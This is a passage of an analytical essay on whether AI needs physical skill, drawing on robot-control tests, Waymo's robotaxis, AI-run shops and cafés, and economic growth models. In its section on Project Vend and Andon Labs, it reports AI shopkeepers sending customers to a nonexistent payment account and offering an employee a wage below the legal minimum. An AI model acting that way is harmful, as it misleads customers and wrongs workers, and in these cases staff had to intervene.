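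Using language models to control robots is also expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in one test with real robots, the best language model completed about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, calculates that a year of progress at the pace since September would reduce this to about three minutes and $12. This projection relies on three months of data, and $12 would still be a high price for three minutes' work.

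### Whether the fast controller is part of the intelligence

A general model can reasonably use a controller as a tool, just as a person who drives a car with automatic braking is still driving. But sometimes the controller contains most of the skill, as when GPT Astra tidied a kitchen using motor skills that researchers had supplied.

A fair rule would credit a model for a controller's work if the model can make a controller for a new task. A pianist likewise gets credit for finger movements too fast to think about individually, because she trained them. By this rule, current models deserve partial credit. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), a robot had to press lift buttons, and Astra, without being asked, wrote a short program that used the camera to guide the movement. It could then reuse the program instead of thinking about every move. Berman and colleagues gave models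 four hours to train controllers for simulated legged robots. The results improved from one generation of Claude to the next, but no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that none of 12 frontier models could write robot programs as reliable as human ones in a single attempt.

This suggests a better argument for Binder's conclusion than the one he gives. A system that could do a robotics engineer's desk work could write and train a controller quick enough to catch the mug, so it would not have to be that quick itself.

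### What would settle the question

If skill with robots follows from general intelligence, models that get better at desk work should also get better at unfamiliar robot tasks, even without training on robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with higher coding scores usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). This is weaker support than it may seem, because the models control robots partly by writing code. Newer models are also better at almost everything, so the two scores would rise together even if companies trained the skills separately.

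The latest leading models don't fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above its predicted rating. Gemini 4 Carbon is far better at coding than its predecessor but only slightly better with robots. Playground believes that some companies have started training their general models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. If so, skill with robots doesn't come automatically with general intelligence, but general intelligence may make it easy to add, which would be enough to support most of Binder's argument.

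The poor results of specialised robot models are little help in deciding the question, because these models are small. Epoch AI found that the largest are typically trained with about 1 per cent of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields.

A system that learned any new desk job within days but still couldn't insert a plug after just as much practice would be evidence for a separate ability. To rule out bad hardware, a person would have to succeed with the same robot, cameras and commands. The test should also allow plenty of time, to rule out slow thinking as the cause. Astra's failures with the plug meet that last condition fairly well, since its attempts normally had a limit of an hour and a socket doesn't move. Faster chips probably wouldn't enable a model to insert the plug, though they would help it catch a falling mug.

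## Waymo's driverless taxis

General AI models still can't reliably load a dishwasher, but a much narrower kind of AI already does physical work on a large scale. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo is therefore a good case for judging how well a machine can do such work, how long the technology takes to develop, and what success implies about intelligence.

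### From a Prius to paid rides

Google started the project in 2009 with Toyota Prius cars, which had to complete ten routes of 100 miles without a person taking over. Waymo dates the first fully driverless ride on public roads to 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, travelled through Austin in a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. A commercial service began in Phoenix in 2018, at first with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in its Phoenix service area in 2020, and in its San Francisco and Los Angeles service areas by the end of 2024.

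It therefore took 11 years to get from the first prototypes to driverless rides for the public, and the early service was tiny. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020, compared with 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019 alone. By June 2026 the driverless total was 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026. By late October it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Growth in California has slowed recently. Rides there fell 3 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides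 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). September was still a record month, with about 357,000 rides a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier.

### How the car drives

Each car has several kinds of sensor, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras detect colour, such as the red of a traffic light. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works in fog. Software combines their data and compares the result with a detailed street map, which helps to locate the car precisely. People make these maps by driving through the streets beforehand. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, one of Waymo's partners, do this driving manually.

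Neural networks trained on recorded traffic then predict what everyone nearby might do. A cyclist approaching a parked van may stop or swerve round it, so the software has to allow for both. Planning software chooses a path that should be safe either way, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Actuation is the easy part of building a driverless taxi, because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects. A robot doing laundry has to handle every item. People had also been driving ordinary cars well for a century, so the hardware was good enough long before the software was. Even so, Waymo needed millions of miles of practice for a skill that, as LeCun often points out, a teenager learns in about 20 hours.

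### The people who still work on each ride

When the software is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote member of staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these people don't steer the car, and that the software may reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. The remote labour per ride was therefore:

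70 people × 168 hours ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 0.029 hours, or 1.8 minutes

At $20 an hour, that would cost about 60 cents a ride. A human driver has to be there for the whole journey and the wait before it.

Waymo and six other companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The Californian data partly fill this gap, showing that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every 100 rides. The advice is sometimes wrong. Federal investigators found that one car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

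People clean, charge and repair Waymo's cars. In Reist (2026), *Cleaning Up Poop*, a depot worker describes the mess some passengers leave in the back seat. A human taxi driver does some of this work between fares, and may also lift a suitcase or help someone to the door. Waymo has automated the driving, which takes up most of a taxi driver's time, but people still do the rest of the job.

### How safe the cars are

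Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas with the record of human drivers in the same places. Its cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The human injury figure is adjusted upward to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

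Earlier studies agree. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo reports that the study found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found injury claims 92 per cent lower than for the general driving population and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars. The second comparison makes it unlikely that newer brakes and sensors account for most of the difference.

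The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction of 68 per cent in crashes serious enough to report to the police (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). That measure includes many minor collisions, some of which the car can do little to avoid. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, several companies' driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers the two are equally common.

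Waymo's comparison has gaps because its human benchmark leaves out freeways and the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so one would expect only three or four in 271 million miles.

### Why the last errors took years

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago. People tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99 per cent, but this proved very hard to predict.

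The seemingly small difference between the two figures matters a great deal at a million rides a week, which Waymo hoped to provide by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*).

| Success per trip | Failures per million trips | At a million trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | one a minute |
| 99.99% | 100 | one every 1 hour 41 minutes |
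| 99.998% (human drivers, counting only injury crashes) | about 16 | one every 10 or 11 hours |
| 99.9997% (Waymo, counting only injury crashes) | about 3 | one every two or three days |

The last two rows are the injury rates above multiplied by 4.25 miles, the average length of a recent ride in California. If every failure injured someone, a taxi that succeeded on 99.99 per cent of its trips would injure people about six times as often as a human driver. Most failures are milder, such as stopping in a bad place, but a city will not tolerate one every minute.

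Rarer errors also take longer to find and fix. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day has ten failures a day if 99 per cent of trips succeed, and several of them may have the same cause. At 99.99 per cent, it has one failure every ten days, and each may be unlike any before it. To check a repair, engineers need 30,000 trips in a row without a failure to be fairly sure that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, by the rule of thumb for robot demonstrations (f ≈ 3/n). Simulation can provide some of this testing, but only for situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

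Waymo was still finding such errors in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive into freeway construction zones at speed, sometimes because the software gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. There were 13 reported incidents in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* gives Waymo's figure of more than 10,000 passages through construction zones a day, or over 600,000 in two months. That is about one incident per 47,000 passages, though the rate on freeways alone must have been higher. Waymo still took its cars off freeways for more than two months.

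A failure rate per trip also may not show when one event affects many cars at once. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that the cars malfunctioned during a power cut in the city and were involved in traffic jams there on 4 July. Because the cars run the same software, hundreds of them may misjudge dead traffic lights on the same evening, whereas a human driver who makes that mistake blocks one junction.

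### Whether the work is economically meaningful

Waymo's taxis do well on the conditions for economically meaningful work set out earlier. Customers pay for the rides and keep coming back. Human help is limited, and Waymo has disclosed much of it, though not always willingly. The taxis also drive more safely than people do.

Cost is Waymo's weak point. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo made an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, and Waymo is spending heavily on new cities, so a typical ride in Phoenix may well make money. But outsiders can't yet tell whether a driverless ride costs less than one with a driver. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9 per cent of the miles they drove in California that quarter.

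The taxis therefore pass the test as valuable work, but not yet as a business.

### Useful work without general intelligence

Waymo's software can drive a taxi across San Francisco, but it can't fold a towel or write a letter. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who debated with Lee, says self-driving cars can handle a wide range of things on the road but can only drive. One such system is enough to prove that the ability to do valuable physical work is not sufficient for general intelligence. The example doesn't settle whether that ability is necessary, because it involves only a narrow system.

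A washing machine also does useful physical work without general intelligence, but nobody thinks of it as intelligent. Driving is a more instructive example because it takes place among strangers who do unexpected things, and people could reasonably have guessed that it required a fairly general mind. People now make the same guess about housework, but a robot that could do the laundry in any home might be as narrow as a Waymo.

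Supporters of the definitional claim can reply that they want AGI to cover a wide range of physical tasks, which Waymo's system doesn't. That is a good reply, but it means that no single physical job can show that a system is general, however hard or lucrative. Better evidence would be a system that drove taxis and then learned within a week to fold towels.

The economic claim is about how much work machines do, and doesn't require any of them to be general. Separate narrow systems could in principle take over driving, then warehouse work, then cleaning. But if each took as long to automate as driving, the process would be very slow.

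### Whether more general AI would spread faster

Lee's main lesson is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. After seeing them at George Mason University, he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects they spread slowly because they had to become more reliable and easier to repair, people had to maintain them, and delivering lunch doesn't make much money.

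The last reason limits how far the example applies. A product with thin margins spreads slowly whether or not it is physical, and a robot that could replace a well-paid worker would attract much more investment. Waymo's tenfold growth in less than two years shows that physical technology can spread quickly, at least from a small base, once the service works and people want it.

The main objection to Lee is that Waymo's slow progress reflects how narrow its software is. Engineers have to map each city, adapt the system to local roads and prepare it for floods and roadworks that any adult would recognise. A more general AI might read the local traffic rules, watch the streets for a while and drive. Cotra thinks the main obstacle for self-driving cars was cognitive, and her view is supported by the fact that people could already drive the same cars well.

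Some of the work for each city may become unnecessary even without general AI. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its goal in 42 per cent of the scenes. They then had copies of the network practise among one another on a map of Singapore, rewarding them for reaching a goal and penalising them for collisions and leaving the road. To keep the driving human-like, they also penalised straying too far from what the network had learned in Boston. Its success rate rose to over 90 per cent without any training on recordings of Singaporean drivers.

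This is promising, but the method still needs a map, and each scene lasted only nine seconds. A 15-minute ride contains 100 such stretches, so even a 1 per cent failure rate in each would lead to a failure on most rides.

General AI would also do little to shorten some other delays. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but Claims Journal reports that it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Waymo is already preparing to operate in Toronto and hopes to carry its first passengers there in 2028. If launching in a new city took 24 months, including six spent only on mapping and engineering, an AI that made both instant would cut the wait to 18 months. The company would still need permits, depots and cars.

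The objection is therefore strongest for the 11 years before 2020, when the cars existed but the software wasn't good enough. AI that could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager would have removed most of that wait. It would have made less difference since then, because Waymo has had to buy cars, win over regulators and drive enough miles to show that its taxis are safe.

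## AI that does physical work through hired people

Waymo automated the driving and kept people for the cleaning and repairs. An AI could instead take over the manager's job and leave the physical work to people. Even the imagined system that breaks the glasses could hire someone to load a dishwasher if it had a bank account and could write a job advertisement. If such hiring works well, AI may not need robots to change how factories, farms and building sites run.

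### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

In spring 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model chose what to stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, which also ran the butter-delivery test, restocked and inspected the shop and charged the model by the hour.

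The shop lost money because of Claude's decisions, not because of the people who restocked it. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send their money to an account that didn't exist. At one point it also promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

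A second phase used newer models and better tools, and added machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was requiring the model to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked purchases before the model could make them. They also had to intervene when it made mistakes. After an employee reported shoplifting, for example, the model tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

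Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, so they were more difficult customers than most. The machine stayed in use after the experiment, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that OpenAI and xAI have Andon Labs machines in their offices too.

### A gift shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs tried the same thing with larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave $100,000 to Luna, an AI agent built on Claude, with instructions to open a store and make a profit (The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*). In Stockholm it gave a café and about $21,000 to Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

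Both agents were fairly good at setting up a business. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one 5-to-15-minute call. It hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

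The agents were worse at running the businesses from day to day. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, saying that Mona forgets an order once it drops out of the text the model can process at one time.

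Luna had a similar problem with staff. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Neither business makes a profit. After about four months, Luna had sold 800 products for roughly $25,000, and its AI computing had cost about $26,000 (Schäfer, *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*). The average sale brought in $31 and the computing for it cost $32, before counting the product, rent or staff. At that rate the AI costs $78,000 a year, which could pay a human shop manager. In November the Stockholm café was still making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t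 turn a profit*).

These losses don't show that working through people is the problem. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a newer Andon Labs test in which three of the latest models started 15 businesses with $1,000 each and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. The test is harsh, since most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, but it suggests that current models can fail at business even when they don't work through people.

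### Who was running the shop

In the blog post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks its "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. But Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

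Both accounts could be accurate. Luna makes most of the decisions, but Carson and his colleagues in the shop correct the ones that make no sense. Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster, and kept asking Carson to pick it up. It also decided against price tags, so that customers would have to phone it for prices, but the staff labelled the goods anyway.

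The people Luna hired therefore contribute judgement as well as physical labour. They notice what the cameras miss and know which instructions to ignore. Anyone who treats them as the AI's actuators will credit the AI with some of their intelligence.

Sometimes the AI held up the work. Two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take their money. They spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

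### Hiring people for errands

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents find people and pay them for errands, such as collecting a parcel. It soon advertised a very large number of sign-ups, but these show only that many people want paid work. When Reece Rogers of *Wired* tried the site that month, he found that much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. This is one person's account of the site's first weeks, and demand may have grown since.

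The Andon Labs businesses are better evidence that agents can hire people for useful work, because their staff have turned up for months and served real customers. However, a company signed the lease, employed the staff and covered the losses for the agents. An agent hiring strangers for errands would need another way to ensure that the work was done and the workers were paid.

### An AI that designs experiments

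AI may be better suited to directing laboratory work than shopkeeping, since the instructions are exact and the results are numerical. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed tests for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, with the aim of reducing the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using material taken from cells instead of living cells.

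GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, and software checked that the laboratory could make them. Automated equipment then mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of producing the test protein fell by about 40 per cent compared with the previous best result. People still prepared and loaded ingredients and helped improve the procedures.

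This is a real gain from physical experiments that the model could not have carried out itself. But it involved only one protein, and simpler search software might also find a cheaper mixture if it could test 36,000 of them. The laboratory was unusually well suited to an AI because engineers had already turned the physical work into a standard set of operations. The AI did not have to identify ambiguous objects, such as the electrical cover mistaken for a coaster.

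### Could AI direction raise physical output tenfold?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think much better AI could make human labour far more productive. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they expect AI to direct people's physical work before robots take it over. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could follow each person's work, advise them as they worked and coordinate a whole building site.

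One estimate of the increase in physical output multiplies three gains: about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from additional manual workers.

2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

The figure for workers comes from studies which found that the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. "Best" means three standard deviations above average, or about one worker in 700 if productivity follows a bell curve. An AI could tell everyone what that worker would do next, but it couldn't give them the same strength or years of practice. Advice also can't remove the limits on some jobs. A lorry driver with a perfect adviser may take a better route but still has to obey the speed limit.

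Evidence from desk work, where advice is easier to follow, points to a smaller gain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped call-centre workers resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour. That assistant was much weaker than today's models, so the gain could now be larger, but 15 per cent is far from a doubling of output.

The threefold gain from better organisation is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But top firms often have newer machines and better locations as well as better managers. They may also attract better workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts part of that advantage twice.

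Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect of better management by experiment. They gave free consulting to Indian textile factories, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with factories that didn't get the same help. An AI that advised every factory for decades could achieve more, particularly if it also coordinated suppliers and customers. But tripling output through management alone would require a gain more than ten times as large.

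The last factor assumes that people whose desk jobs disappear will take up manual work. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, 63 per cent of US jobs need someone on site. If everyone in the other 37 per cent moved into on-site work, the number of on-site workers would grow by a factor of about 1.6 (100 ÷ 63). The increase could be much larger in construction and manufacturing if most of the newcomers went there instead of into shops and hospitals. The overall increase would be much smaller in countries such as Ghana, where few jobs can be done remotely.

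Adding workers also doesn't increase output proportionally unless they have more tools. If a building site doubles its builders but not its cranes, the builders will spend some of their time waiting for a crane. People who switch from other jobs may also be poorly suited to the work, as a 60-year-old accountant might be to roofing.

The table compares Davidson and Hadshar's estimate with more cautious figures. These are guesses too, but they stay closer to the measured gains.

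| Source of gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious guess | Reason for the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.2 | Advice can't replace strength and practice |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 | Top firms have other advantages besides management |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 | Fewer people can move, and they must share tools |
| Combined | about 10 | about 2.5 | |

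Even 2.5 times today's physical output would be a very large change. Spread over ten years, it would mean growth of nearly 10 per cent a year. That growth would then stop, because an organisation can't keep improving for ever with the same people and machines. Davidson and Hadshar also treat the increase as a one-time gain, which they expect robots to overtake later.

Both estimates assume an AI that manages at least as well as the best people, so the losses in San Francisco and Stockholm don't refute them. The losses do show that AI doesn't yet manage that well. Carson's habit of ignoring some of Luna's instructions also suggests that an AI that gives bad advice would get little out of its workers, however many cameras they wore.

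### Whether it is the AI's own work

An architect can take much of the credit for a house without being able to lay a brick. People readily say that she built it, but nobody would hire her as a bricklayer because of that. Luna can't hand goods to customers, so it is more like the architect than like a human shop manager, who can usually serve customers herself when a clerk is ill.

The earlier rule for robot controllers, which credits a model only with skills it can itself build into a controller, leads to a similar answer. Luna didn't teach Carson to carry boxes or recognise an electrical cover. An AI that talked a beginner through wiring a house would deserve credit for knowing how to wire it, while credit for handling the cable would still belong to the beginner.

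If hired labour counted as the AI's own, a simple program that paid a cleaner every Friday would count as able to clean houses. Anyone who accepts the definitional claim should therefore reject hiring as a way to meet it. The coffee test and the Metaculus question rule out such help.

The same answer has to apply to the economic claim that AI can't transform the economy without doing physical work. If directing people doesn't count as doing physical work, and Davidson and Hadshar are right about a tenfold gain, the claim is probably false, because physical output would have grown on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution while people still did the physical work. If the gain were 2.5 times, the claim could still be true, because a single increase that size falls well short of Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI.

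Estimates of remote work also understate what AI could do by hiring people. A café manager normally works on the premises, but Mona did much of the job from a data centre. The baristas' work is harder to take over, and an AI that depends on baristas can expand only as fast as it can hire them.

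## How far the economy could grow if only remote work were automated

Estimates of how much the economy would grow if AI did every remote job but no physical ones range from less than 20 per cent to more than tenfold. Broader forecasts vary just as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists predictions that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI will progress. In the case of remote work, they disagree about how far an abundance of it could make up for a shortage of physical work.

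### A formula for two kinds of work

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, an input that becomes cheap and plentiful takes a shrinking share of total spending. American farming, for example, produces far more than it used to but now makes up only 1 or 2 per cent of the economy. When σ is above 1, the share grows, as it did for British textiles after the power loom.

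The usual formula for combining two inputs is:

Y = [a·R^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, R is remote work, P is physical work, and a is the weight on remote work. Suppose that a is 0.5 and that R, P and Y all equal 1 today. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/R + 0.5/P)

Ten times as much remote work raises output to 1.82. As R grows without limit, 0.5/R shrinks to nothing and output approaches 1/0.5, so it can at most double. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is:

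P × (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the ceiling is 2⁴, or 16 times today's output. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough remote work can make up for any shortage of physical work.

AI would also free the half of the workforce that does remote work in this example. If they all moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, P would double, and so would each ceiling. This assumes that capital keeps pace, because twice as many physical workers would need twice as many tools, vehicles and buildings.

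| σ | Output with 10 times the remote work | With 1,000 times | With unlimited remote work | Unlimited, and P doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |
| 10 | 5.3 | 464 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work produces most of the possible gain, and further data centres add almost nothing. When σ is 0.8, even a thousandfold increase produces only about half of the possible gain.

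### Epoch AI's estimate

Matthew Barnett applied this formula in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He had GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely, but only 13 per cent of occupations had five most important tasks that could all be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman estimated that 37 per cent of whole occupations could be done remotely. Barnett suspects their figure is higher because the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what they could do adequately from home.

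His evidence on σ is more debatable. In 2020 about a third of American workers switched to remote work, but output fell by only about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to such data gave him a σ of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt". He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and the reviewers' correction for publication bias suggested a value nearer 4. He uses 0.5 as a pessimistic lower limit, a figure economists have used for substitution between food and everything else people buy.

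Barnett then supposed that AI increased the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000 times and that half of the displaced workers moved into physical jobs. With σ at 0.5, US output roughly doubles. With σ at 10, it grows more than tenfold, which he considers more likely. Over a decade, that is annual growth of about 7 per cent in the first case and more than 25 per cent in the second. Ten billion digital workers would need the equivalent of roughly 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which he thought feasible in the early 2030s.

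In the pessimistic case, much of the gain comes from displaced workers moving into physical jobs. Unlimited remote work alone would multiply output by 1/0.66, or about 1.5. The displaced workers increase physical work by a factor of 1.26, which brings the total to 1.9. In the optimistic case, the formula gives about 30-fold growth if there is 100 times as much remote work, and 300-fold if there is 1,000 times as much. But Barnett calls only a tenfold expansion probable, and says a hundredfold one isn't out of the question.

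The pandemic is poor evidence for a σ of 10. An accountant who began working from home changed where she worked, but her work did not replace a nurse's or a lorry driver's. The jobs that moved online were also the easiest to move, and the government was spending heavily to support the economy. Barnett considers the possibility that output held up because much more work can be done remotely than people thought. He argues that this makes no difference, since AI could then take over a larger share of all work. But it does affect the size of the gain. With σ at 0.5, remote work would need a weight of 90 per cent for the ceiling to reach tenfold before anyone changed jobs, and his own count of tasks gives 34 per cent.

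Comparing skilled and unskilled workers has a similar problem, because surgeons are skilled but work on site, while many call-centre workers have no degree but could work from home. There is also no reason to expect σ to stay constant during a thousandfold change. A bank can easily replace its cashiers with an app, but once it has closed its branches, a better app won't replace the people who clean its offices.

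Epoch AI uses a lower value in its own growth model, *GATE* (2025), which combines forecasts of computing power with a model of investment and automation. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model's default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. With this value and Barnett's other assumptions, his calculation implies that output can rise to at most 2.4 times its present level.

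### The bottleneck argument

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done the most to develop the case for low ceilings. He calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links", an idea that goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that Kremer named the model after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's other parts, however good, could not make up for a bad seal.

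Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities. They use the same ceiling as above, with the tasks' share of GDP in place of a. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 per cent to output if σ is 0.5. They assume that cognitive work of the kind a remote worker could do accounts for a third of GDP, which is half of what labour earns. Their preferred σ is 0.3, which gives:

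(1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

Unlimited cognitive work would therefore add less than 20 per cent to output. The gain would be 50 per cent if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

The value of 0.3 for σ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Most find values below 1, and one review puts the average at 0.3. This supports a low σ for tasks in general, but the studies did not compare remote work with physical work. Jones and Tonetti's figures on computers are more relevant, because computing is the closest precedent so far for remote work becoming almost free. Between about 2000 and the mid-2020s, computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, although businesses had far more computing power. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

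AI might break this pattern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. An AI that did every remote job would make that decision too, so some of what has held computers back would disappear. The physical tasks would remain, however, and they limit how far the economy could grow in this scenario.

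Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how quickly automation will advance. It forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. But much of the dispute is about when machines will take over the remaining tasks, so a person could accept Bayesian Investor's date and still agree with Jones that the economy can grow little before then.

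### One task in twenty

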